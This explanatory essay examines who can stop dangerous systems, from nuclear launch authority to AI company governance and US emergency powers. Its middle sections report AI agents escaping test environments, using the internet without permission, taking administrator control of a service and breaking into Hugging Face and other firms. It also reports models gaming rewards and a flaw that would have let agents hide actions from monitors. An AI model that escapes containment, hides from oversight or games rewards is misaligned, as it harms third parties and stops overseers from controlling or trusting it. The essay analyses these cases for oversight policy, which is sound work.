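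The simplest arrangement is a line of succession. In the United States, the vice president comes first, followed by the leaders of the two houses of Congress and then the cabinet. Since 1980, one cabinet member has stayed away when the rest of the leadership gathers, so that one bomb cannot kill everyone in line. A British prime minister can secretly appoint up to three "nuclear deputies" from within the government, a practice that lapsed after the Cold War and resumed in 2001. India says it has alternative chains of command for retaliation. China has no known procedure. North Korea took a week to name a new supreme commander after Kim Jong Il died in 2011.

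Succession makes it more likely that somebody can give the order, but that person may be badly prepared. Lewis and Tertrais ask whether an unelected cabinet secretary could legitimately decide the fate of tens of millions of people. If the leader is only out of contact, a successor might order a launch while the real president was trying to stop it, and a system designed for one decider would briefly have two. Experts have also debated whether American law would let a higher-ranking official who turned up late take the presidency back from a lower-ranking successor.

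Another answer is predelegation, which President Eisenhower adopted in 1957. Under a procedure called Furtherance, senior American commanders, and possibly the officers just below them, could use nuclear weapons if there was no time for the president to decide or they could not reach him. The arrangement lasted until 1968. It made decapitation much less useful to an enemy, but a broken telephone line or a confused report during a crisis could have let several people make the decision at once. The most alarmed commander might then have started the war, as in the unilateralist's curse.

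Governments can reduce that danger by limiting what they delegate. From 1965 until 1992, the commander of NORAD had advance permission to use only low-yield defensive weapons, and only over American and Canadian territory or waters. He had to keep trying to reach civilian leaders before using these weapons. A mistake could still have been terrible, but it would not have destroyed a Soviet city. Britain's Royal Air Force had broader permission during the Cold War. It could retaliate after a nuclear attack if it could not reach the prime minister or his or her deputies.

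Britain now relies mainly on "letters of last resort". Each prime minister since 1972 has written four, one for the commander of each missile submarine, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. The options offered to past prime ministers have included retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. An enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the prime minister, because the submarines already carry the instructions. The letters also let a prime minister decide calmly, over months rather than minutes. And since nobody else knows what they contain, a prime minister who thinks retaliation would be pointless can order restraint without weakening deterrence.

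The main danger is that a commander could open the letter by mistake. British submarines need no code from shore to fire, so a crew that mistook a long communications failure for the destruction of the country could carry out an order to retaliate for an attack that never happened. In 1962 the crew of the submarine B-59, which was out of contact, badly misread what was happening around them. Even after a real attack, the commander would be reading a letter that the prime minister wrote without knowing who would be responsible or whether the war would already be over. If the letter tells the commander to use his own judgement, it in effect delegates the launch decision to him in advance.

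Russia has a Soviet-era system called Perimeter that can pass on a launch order only if three conditions hold: the Kremlin or the General Staff has switched it on, nuclear explosions on Russian territory have been confirmed, and all contact with the political and military leadership has been lost. Officers on duty can then fire rockets that transmit the launch order to the nuclear forces. The system makes retaliation more likely after an attack that kills or cuts off the leadership, and it might also have let a Soviet leader wait when a warning was doubtful.

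The three conditions provide less protection than they seem to, because the last two are likely to occur together. A single nuclear accident or terrorist bomb in Moscow could both register as an explosion and cut off the leadership. If the system were on, the officers would be the only remaining safeguard. They would be in a harder position than Petrov was in 1983 because, unlike him, they would have no superiors to report their doubts to.

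People often confuse Perimeter with the "Dead Hand", a fully automatic system that Soviet planners considered but, according to Lewis and Tertrais, never built. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the Soviet "dead hand" a precedent for automating launch decisions in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). If Lewis and Tertrais are right, the Soviet case is only a partial precedent, because the planners chose to keep human officers in the system.

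North Korea may have gone further. A law it adopted in September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan made in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law is meant to deter the United States and South Korea from trying to kill Kim Jong Un, whose death might otherwise leave nobody authorized to order a strike. Outsiders do not know whether "automatically" means that a machine decides or that officers have standing orders to launch.

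The law's threshold is lower than Perimeter's, because it requires only that the command system be in danger, not that a nuclear weapon has exploded. A conventional attack on a headquarters could therefore lead to a nuclear strike even if the attacker did not intend to kill Kim. So could a power failure or a cyberattack that officers mistook for the start of an invasion. North Korea may be exaggerating to deter its enemies, but officers who take the law literally could start a war that Kim did not want.

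### Pledges to keep humans in control

Artificial intelligence could make it easier to automate more of these decisions. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build more capable AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time to decide in a crisis, making it more tempting to delegate the launch decision to AI. They accept that delegation might make decisions more rational. But AI systems can overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and an adversary may be able to manipulate the systems.

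By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. It lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. The wording of the others varies considerably:

| State | Latest commitment listed |
|---|---|
| United States | In May 2026, to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
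| Britain and France | In 2024, in a summit document on military AI that both endorsed, to keep human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use; both had made the same pledge in 2022, jointly with the United States, and France cited that pledge again in its report to the 2026 treaty conference |
| Russia | In its report to a 2026 treaty conference, that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role |
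| China | In November 2025, that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control; in 2024, jointly with the United States, that the decision to use nuclear weapons must be too |
| India | In February 2026, that decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Supports human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The American, British and French wording covers the information that reaches the leader as well as the launch itself. India's statement mentions only the decision, so it appears to let a machine assess the warning and recommend a response, provided a person approves it. Even the stronger wording leaves room for this, because a person can be "in the loop" while reading a summary written by an AI system, with no time to look at the data behind it.

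States have not agreed on what the terms for human control mean. Since 2012, the Pentagon has said that a human is "in the loop" when a person must select and authorise each of a weapon's targets. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop an automated action. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also found limited clarity about national positions. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle of human control.

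Perimeter would arguably satisfy most of these pledges because officers transmit the order, which suggests that they exclude little. The pledges also do not specify how many humans should be in control. One exhausted president accepting a machine's recommendation in the last minute counts as human control, as do three leaders who question it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such promises. They think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind, which have the most to fear from a disarming first strike.

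### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, has argued that AI lacks the empathy and grasp of context that a crisis requires. Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks a machine that assumed everyone acted rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that the officials avoided.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne then had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 crisis games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. No model ever chose to give in, even when losing,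 though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

Time limits also mattered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more readily when the game had a known end point. This weakens the hope that machines would be calmer than people under a deadline. But a deadline in a game is different from missiles in flight, because a player who knows the last turn is coming has less reason to worry about what happens afterwards.

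The games gave both sides a crisis and a list of actions that included nuclear weapons, so frequent use partly reflects the design, and the results do not show that a language model would recommend a real nuclear strike 95% of the time. The sample was also small, at 21 games, and all three companies have since released newer models. The finding that no model gave in may be more informative, because Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban crisis with concessions that each could have refused.

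The models were also playing leaders, whereas AI is more likely to be used to advise one. To predict the effect of an AI adviser, we would need to know what the model recommends in that role and how often the leader follows it. Suppose a president would wrongly launch on 10% of false alarms without help, and follows the model's advice half the time. If the model wrongly recommends launching on 30% of false alarms, the president's error rate rises to 20%. If it does so on only 2%, the rate falls to 6%. Whether the model makes the president more or less dangerous therefore depends on how well it recognises false alarms. Payne's games measure how rivals escalate, not whether a model can tell a real attack from a false alarm caused by a faulty computer chip.

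AI advice could also undermine joint authority without changing any rule. If a president, a defence minister and a general all consult the same model, they may make the same mistake, and requiring all three to agree would add much less protection than it appears to. Using separate models might help, but only if their training data and weaknesses differed.

Researchers could study much of this in experiments with people. In Weiner and Kütt's virtual-reality simulation, for example, half the participants could receive advice from a language model while the other half decided alone. If some warnings were real and others false, researchers could count how often each group mistook a false warning for a real one, or a real one for a false one. They could also test whether people still question the advice when they have only a few minutes to decide, and none of the governments' pledges guarantees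 that they will.

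## Who can stop a model inside an AI company

Governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the people who decide whether a powerful AI model keeps running mostly work for the company that built it. Their drastic step is usually to halt a training run, a test or a planned release. The wrongful action is therefore a needless halt, and the missed action is letting a dangerous model run. A needless halt wastes money and time, but the company can start again afterwards.

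### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They had a clear legal right to do so. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary, and the directors' duty was to its mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

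The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples. In a podcast interview the following May, Helen Toner, one of the four, said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had more than once given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the complaint matters for any system in which a board checks an executive, because part-time directors know mostly what the executive tells them.

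By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

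The directors had used a valid power and lost, because they could not make anyone stay and work for the replacement they chose. The New York Times reported that Toner had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. If all the directors had believed that, they could have held out. But directors will seldom use a check that works only if they are willing to accept the company's ruin.

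But the crisis was a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors had also asked employees to give up a popular leader and a large sum of money without showing them any evidence. A board that held back one model and used test results to explain why would be asking much less of employees, some of whom might have run the tests themselves.

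### The rules at five companies

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a safety and security committee to advise the full board, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024). Altman was one of its first members, so he was helping to supervise himself. He left that September, when the committee gained the power to delay a release. In 2025 Delaware's attorney general accepted terms for OpenAI's restructuring that kept the committee under the non-profit foundation and confirmed that it could halt releases.

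The table summarises who decides at five leading companies. It relies on their published frameworks, most of which date from 2025. The companies revise these frameworks often.

| Company | Who decides on a release or a halt | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its leadership, after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | The foundation board's safety and security committee |
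| Anthropic | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | The board, most of whose members a separate trust may choose |
| Google | An internal governance body that reviews the safety case | Alphabet's board, though two founders hold most of the votes |
| Meta | Senior executives | Mark Zuckerberg, who is chief executive and holds most of the votes |
| xAI | Managers assigned to particular risks | Elon Musk, who controls its parent company, SpaceX |

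At Meta and xAI, an internal reviewer can ultimately only advise. Zuckerberg's votes would let him replace directors who tried to fire him, as OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have similar power at Google. Only OpenAI and Anthropic give someone who is neither an executive nor a large shareholder a formal way to refuse. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but as Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

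A company can also commit in advance to stopping when a model reaches a certain level of danger. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It dropped the promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

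The case for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may reach dangerous capabilities first. That is a reasonable argument against a long halt, but a weaker one against a halt of a few weeks, which would rarely change who leads. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's own estimate of its rivals' secret progress, and it excuses the company from stopping in a close race, when executives have the strongest motive to cut corners.

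### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were working as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. They got out of their test environment and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The incident report OpenAI published in August shows that its staff had at least three earlier chances to step in.

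Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents in a hacking test exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in the same test, which were again exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders shut the service down and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

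The decision of 27 June did the most harm, because it came two weeks before the attack and nobody was short of time. OpenAI's report names no senior leader who considered stopping the test, and it states that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance. So in practice a few people on call were deciding whether the test continued. Stanislav Petrov was in a similar position in 1983, but unlike OpenAI's staff, he was right to dismiss the warning he received.

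If each of the three warnings had an independent 80% chance of ending the tests, all three would fail only 0.8% of the time. So either the chance was much lower or the failures had a common cause. A plausible common cause is that staff expected strange behaviour in a hacking test and treated it as a fault to repair. But we can tell these warnings from the harmless ones only in hindsight. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. We would still need to know how many similar alerts were harmless before judging the people on call.

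After 8 July, OpenAI was slow to detect what its agents were doing. Hugging Face ended the attack itself two days after noticing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

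An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it matched stolen credentials to the Hugging Face attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it disclosed the incident publicly. Nearly all of the delay in telling Hugging Face occurred because OpenAI did not yet know about the incident.

Stopping the models completely took longer than deciding to contain them. Responders began disabling the hacking test within hours of the 19 July alert, but it took them until 23 July to report that all work with the responsible family of models had been shut down. OpenAI stopped training and running the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down a version it had missed. A chief executive who orders a halt still depends on staff who know where every copy of a model is running.

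Outsiders examined only part of this history. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the decision of 27 June and the response after 19 July, so the public knows about both mainly from OpenAI, whose staff made the decisions.

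### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions and send the most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers.

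On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, an unresolved doubt should stop it. If one team thinks an alert is false and another disagrees, their disagreement most naturally counts as an unresolved doubt, so the activity should pause. A single doubting team would then be able to force a halt, just as any of the three engineers in the earlier example can stop an experiment.

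Pausing after every unresolved alert will cause many needless halts. If, for example, one serious alert in 50 is real, pausing every time is still the better policy when missing a real alert does more than 49 times as much harm as a needless pause. A pause of a few hours does little harm compared with an attack on another company or something worse.

OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI tested them on an incident its engineers had already studied, so the monitors may do worse on a new one. People may also learn to dismiss alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer. A 30-minute deadline helps only if a tired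 employee with a queue of alerts doesn't start dismissing them too quickly.

The monitors may also become less reliable. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman has said that reading a model's written reasoning may work less well as advanced models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The people with the power to stop a model could then lose the evidence they would use to decide when to stop it.

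### The August pause and the restart

While investigating the attack, OpenAI was preparing a more capable model, Astra, which it says took no part in the incident. On 7 August it announced that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, a level its Preparedness Framework calls "Critical". It said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

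On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and earning rewards. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development for safety reasons.

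OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of why it paused the training. It told reporters in August that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company paused the training after the incident to secure its systems. The difference matters for judging whether the written rule worked. If the "Critical" threshold caused the pause, the framework restrained the company much as intended, but if the attack caused it, OpenAI stopped because something had already gone wrong. OpenAI did not give the dates of the two-week pause in either post, so outsiders cannot check whether it began before or after the attack.

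Altman publicly defended the slowdown, writing in a post that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and the board committee oversees both. OpenAI did not say who had proposed the pause, whether anyone had objected, or whether the committee would have insisted if the executives had refused. Because Altman, the chief executive, supported the pause, it does not show whether anyone could have imposed one on him.

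The restart raises the same question with more at stake. OpenAI resumed its large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. Four days later it confirmed that Astra had reached the "Critical" level and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. In a simulated version of the hacking test, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never tried. This is real evidence of improvement, but OpenAI designed the test after the attack, trained the model and judged the result. It named nobody outside the company whose approval it had needed.

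The incident report, published two days before the restart, lists an unfinished task to "clarify decision rights" for incidents in which models act against their developers' intentions. Those rights include pausing an activity and approving its return. OpenAI was therefore making one of its largest restart decisions while still working out who should approve restarts, at least in emergencies. Some safety proposals would let any one person stop a model but require several to restart it.

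### What other companies found when they looked

Anthropic had been halting smaller pieces of work for months. In February 2026 its staff noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks, so they discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April they froze changes to the training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. No outside event forced either decision. Both were less disruptive than abandoning a model, which probably made it easier for engineers to get agreement.

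These efforts missed the tests that Anthropic's partners ran. On 30 July the company reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during such tests. The earliest case dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began the review that found it. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account gives little reason to disagree, since the company says it generally checked only a sample of test records afterwards. It has also conceded that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

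Anthropic then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Yet in mid-August it had said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. That statement is compatible with these suspensions, because Anthropic suspended only part of its training. But a promise to "pause" is hard for outsiders to enforce when the company chooses what to call a pause.

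Other companies reported later or under pressure. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked a company after an outside tester mistakenly left it with internet access. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Australia learned on 10 September that its Medicare system had been breached in June.

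A long gap before disclosure can mean that a company did not know, or that it knew and waited. Most of Anthropic's gap came before anyone looked. Google's disclosure is more troubling because it was prompted by a newspaper's question, though we can't tell from that how long Google's managers had known. Slow reporting can do harm even when a company has already stopped its own model. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had gone public, so if one company waits a week to disclose, another company's agents may run for a week longer.

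### September's pause and the model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's new controls failed to prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India gives the date as September 20, which was 23 days after the large run restarted, although OpenAI has not said that the same run was involved. This time the company paused training and testing of its most capable models within days and told the public while the pause was in force.

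OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the new environments and it had fixed the flaws they found. The public did not hear about the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood had reported several weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The findings were reported three weeks too late for anyone to use them to object before training resumed.

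On 28 September OpenAI also put off releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had cleared four weeks earlier. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". KTVU reports that researchers inside OpenAI had raised the safety concerns, and that the company had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

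This is the best evidence from 2026 that people below the chief executive can affect a release. OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to bring Altman back against the board's wishes, and in 2026 some of them apparently used it to hold back a product he presumably wanted to sell. They had influence both times because OpenAI cannot easily replace its researchers. But that influence is informal. Nobody has reported that they had a vote, and the executives might have overruled them if a rival had released a similar model that week.

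### Pressure from rivals and shareholders

OpenAI said in November that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. OpenAI has an interest in advertising its sacrifices, but halting its best models for days was almost certainly expensive.

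On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of its models and more work on making them behave as intended, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to such projects. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and the delay of at least six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

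Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Going public could have made a delay harder, since shareholders can sell and directors watch the share price. Eleven days later, Anthropic chose to delay anyway. Investors had some notice that this could happen, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors can weigh its mission against profit. But Amodei, the chief executive, also favoured this delay. A harder test would come if the trustees or the board wanted to stop a model that he wanted to train, and employees with newly valuable shares had to choose between them.

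Outside assessors could make it harder for a company to hide reasons to stop a model. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months and may publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under September's White House accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge to let evaluators see what employees can see.

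The assessors will not be able to stop a training run. They can only inform the person who decides, like the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in a nuclear launch. A warning published before the model is released could still give a board or a group of researchers the kind of evidence that OpenAI's directors failed to offer in 2023.

Altman warned in September that AI could go very badly if power became concentrated in one person or company. Amodei's proposals go beyond outside assessment. He wants regulators to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use when they judge the risk unacceptable. A chief executive could not dismiss those regulators, and employees could not reverse a regulator's order by threatening to resign.

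## Government power over advanced AI in an emergency

No American regulator has the power that Amodei wants. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (Slaughter and May, 2026) explains that the United States has no single law governing AI. A president who wanted to shut down a model or halt a training run would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for factories, foreign trade and radio stations. President Trump says those laws are enough, but *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports experts' warnings that they are untested on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

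### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could make companies produce what the military needed. The act lets the president put government contracts ahead of a company's other work, allocate materials and facilities, and collect information from industry. According to the Mercatus Center, it defines "national defense" broadly, to include homeland security and emergency preparedness.

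Nothing in the Defense Production Act plainly lets a president forbid a company to train a model. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 legal memo, describes two indirect routes. The government could use its priority power to order a company that failed to meet safety conditions to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, or use its allocation power to reserve scarce chips for companies that met the conditions. The memo calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act, and no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the priority power to get more masks and ventilators made, not to stop anyone from making something. Trump likewise invoked the act in October 2026 to help finance oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era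 Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

Lawyers disagree about how far the power to collect information goes. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report their safety tests, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that no part of the act fits an order to hand over a model for government review. The Institute for Law & AI memo is more favorable to the government, and considers it legally dubious to object that the act covers production and not restriction. But the memo was defending a duty to report, which is a much lighter burden on a company than submitting a model for approval. An order to stop would be a heavier burden than either, so its legal basis would be weak even if the memo is right.

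Another section of the act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects the companies from antitrust suits for carrying them out. AI companies could use it to agree on a joint pause or a common pace of training. This may be the most useful part of the act for slowing AI down, since OpenAI complained that pausing alone in September put it at a disadvantage. But it depends on a president who wants a pause, and any major developer could refuse to join.

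Officials may also use the act as a threat. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using it to press the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, an official said the government could have forced Nvidia to shift more production to military projects. The Pentagon denied that the discussions took place. If they did, officials saw the act as a way to influence a decision that the law does not let them make. The same pressure could make a company stop a dangerous model or restart one it had stopped.

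### Economic sanctions and radio stations

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The Institute for Law & AI memo cites a count in which it was the sole or main law behind 65 of 71 declared emergencies. However, the threat must come at least substantially from abroad. The act might help if a foreign group were using an American model to attack power stations, because the president could try to cut off foreign customers. It is poorly suited to a case where an American company loses control of its own model in an American data centre.

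The act also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether that covers model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Courts may not decide such questions in the president's favour. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorise Trump's tariffs.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch for advanced AI. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president can shut down certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, or have the government take control of them. Most computers in a data centre arguably emit such radiation. But the section covers only devices suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, a condition that fits radio beacons better than AI chips. According to the memo, no president has ever used the section. Shutting down a data centre would also cut off its other users, possibly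 including hospitals and banks.

Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject an attempt to base a review of AI models on either law. They were not writing about a runaway model, and judges might be more lenient if lives were in immediate danger.

### What courts and Congress could do

An order with a doubtful legal basis might still work for a while. In April 1952 President Truman had his commerce secretary seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. It took about eight weeks for the Supreme Court to rule that he had no such power. If a company obeyed an order to halt a model while it went to court, even two weeks would give engineers time to examine the model. But a judge could suspend the order within days.

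Court review after the fact works better for an order to halt an AI model than for most emergency measures, because a company that wins its case can restart the model. The larger problem may be that a president whose lawyers expect to lose in court might wait for clearer proof of danger, which makes it more likely that the government fails to act when it should.

Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. Congress has more control over the Defense Production Act because, as Phillips reports, the Act will expire in December 2026 unless lawmakers renew it. Lawmakers will be busy that month, as The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists government funding and several major programmes that run out on 11 December.

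Democrats will control both chambers by wide margins from January, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). They could write a law stating who may halt an AI model, on what evidence and for how long. It might let one official order a ten-day halt that would lapse unless a court extended it. The official could then act quickly, and the time limit would reduce the harm from a mistake. Trump could veto the bill, however.

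### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In its first big confrontation with an AI company in 2026, the government wanted to loosen limits on a model, not stop one. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Defense Department to rule out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought them too unreliable. On 27 February, after months of argument, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was having the company designated a "supply-chain risk".

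Anthropic sued, with mixed results. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, that one court permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds. An appeals court upheld another designation, which lets the Defense Department remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

The president could therefore decide alone what the government bought, but the courts limited how far his officials could punish a company that refused the government's terms. The courts intervened only after the government had acted, and by then some contractors had become wary of using Claude. The dispute also shows why a general power to give AI companies orders would be risky. A president might use it to make a company remove safeguards, so a law meant to prevent catastrophe should authorize only orders to stop.

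### Eighteen days of export controls

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) compares it to the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in 2023. The order says it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats.

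Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A company with many foreign engineers would struggle to keep developing a model under this rule, although the letter did not order Anthropic to stop training or switch anything off.

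The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the basis was probably a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce sent one to Nvidia in 2022 about chips for China and Russia, but had never before used export controls this way on access to an AI model. An essay for the Harvard Law Review questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export under the rules.

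No other agency reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, address them and cooperate on them. It also says officials had allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5 the week before the withdrawal, which suggests that the restrictions had affected Americans too.

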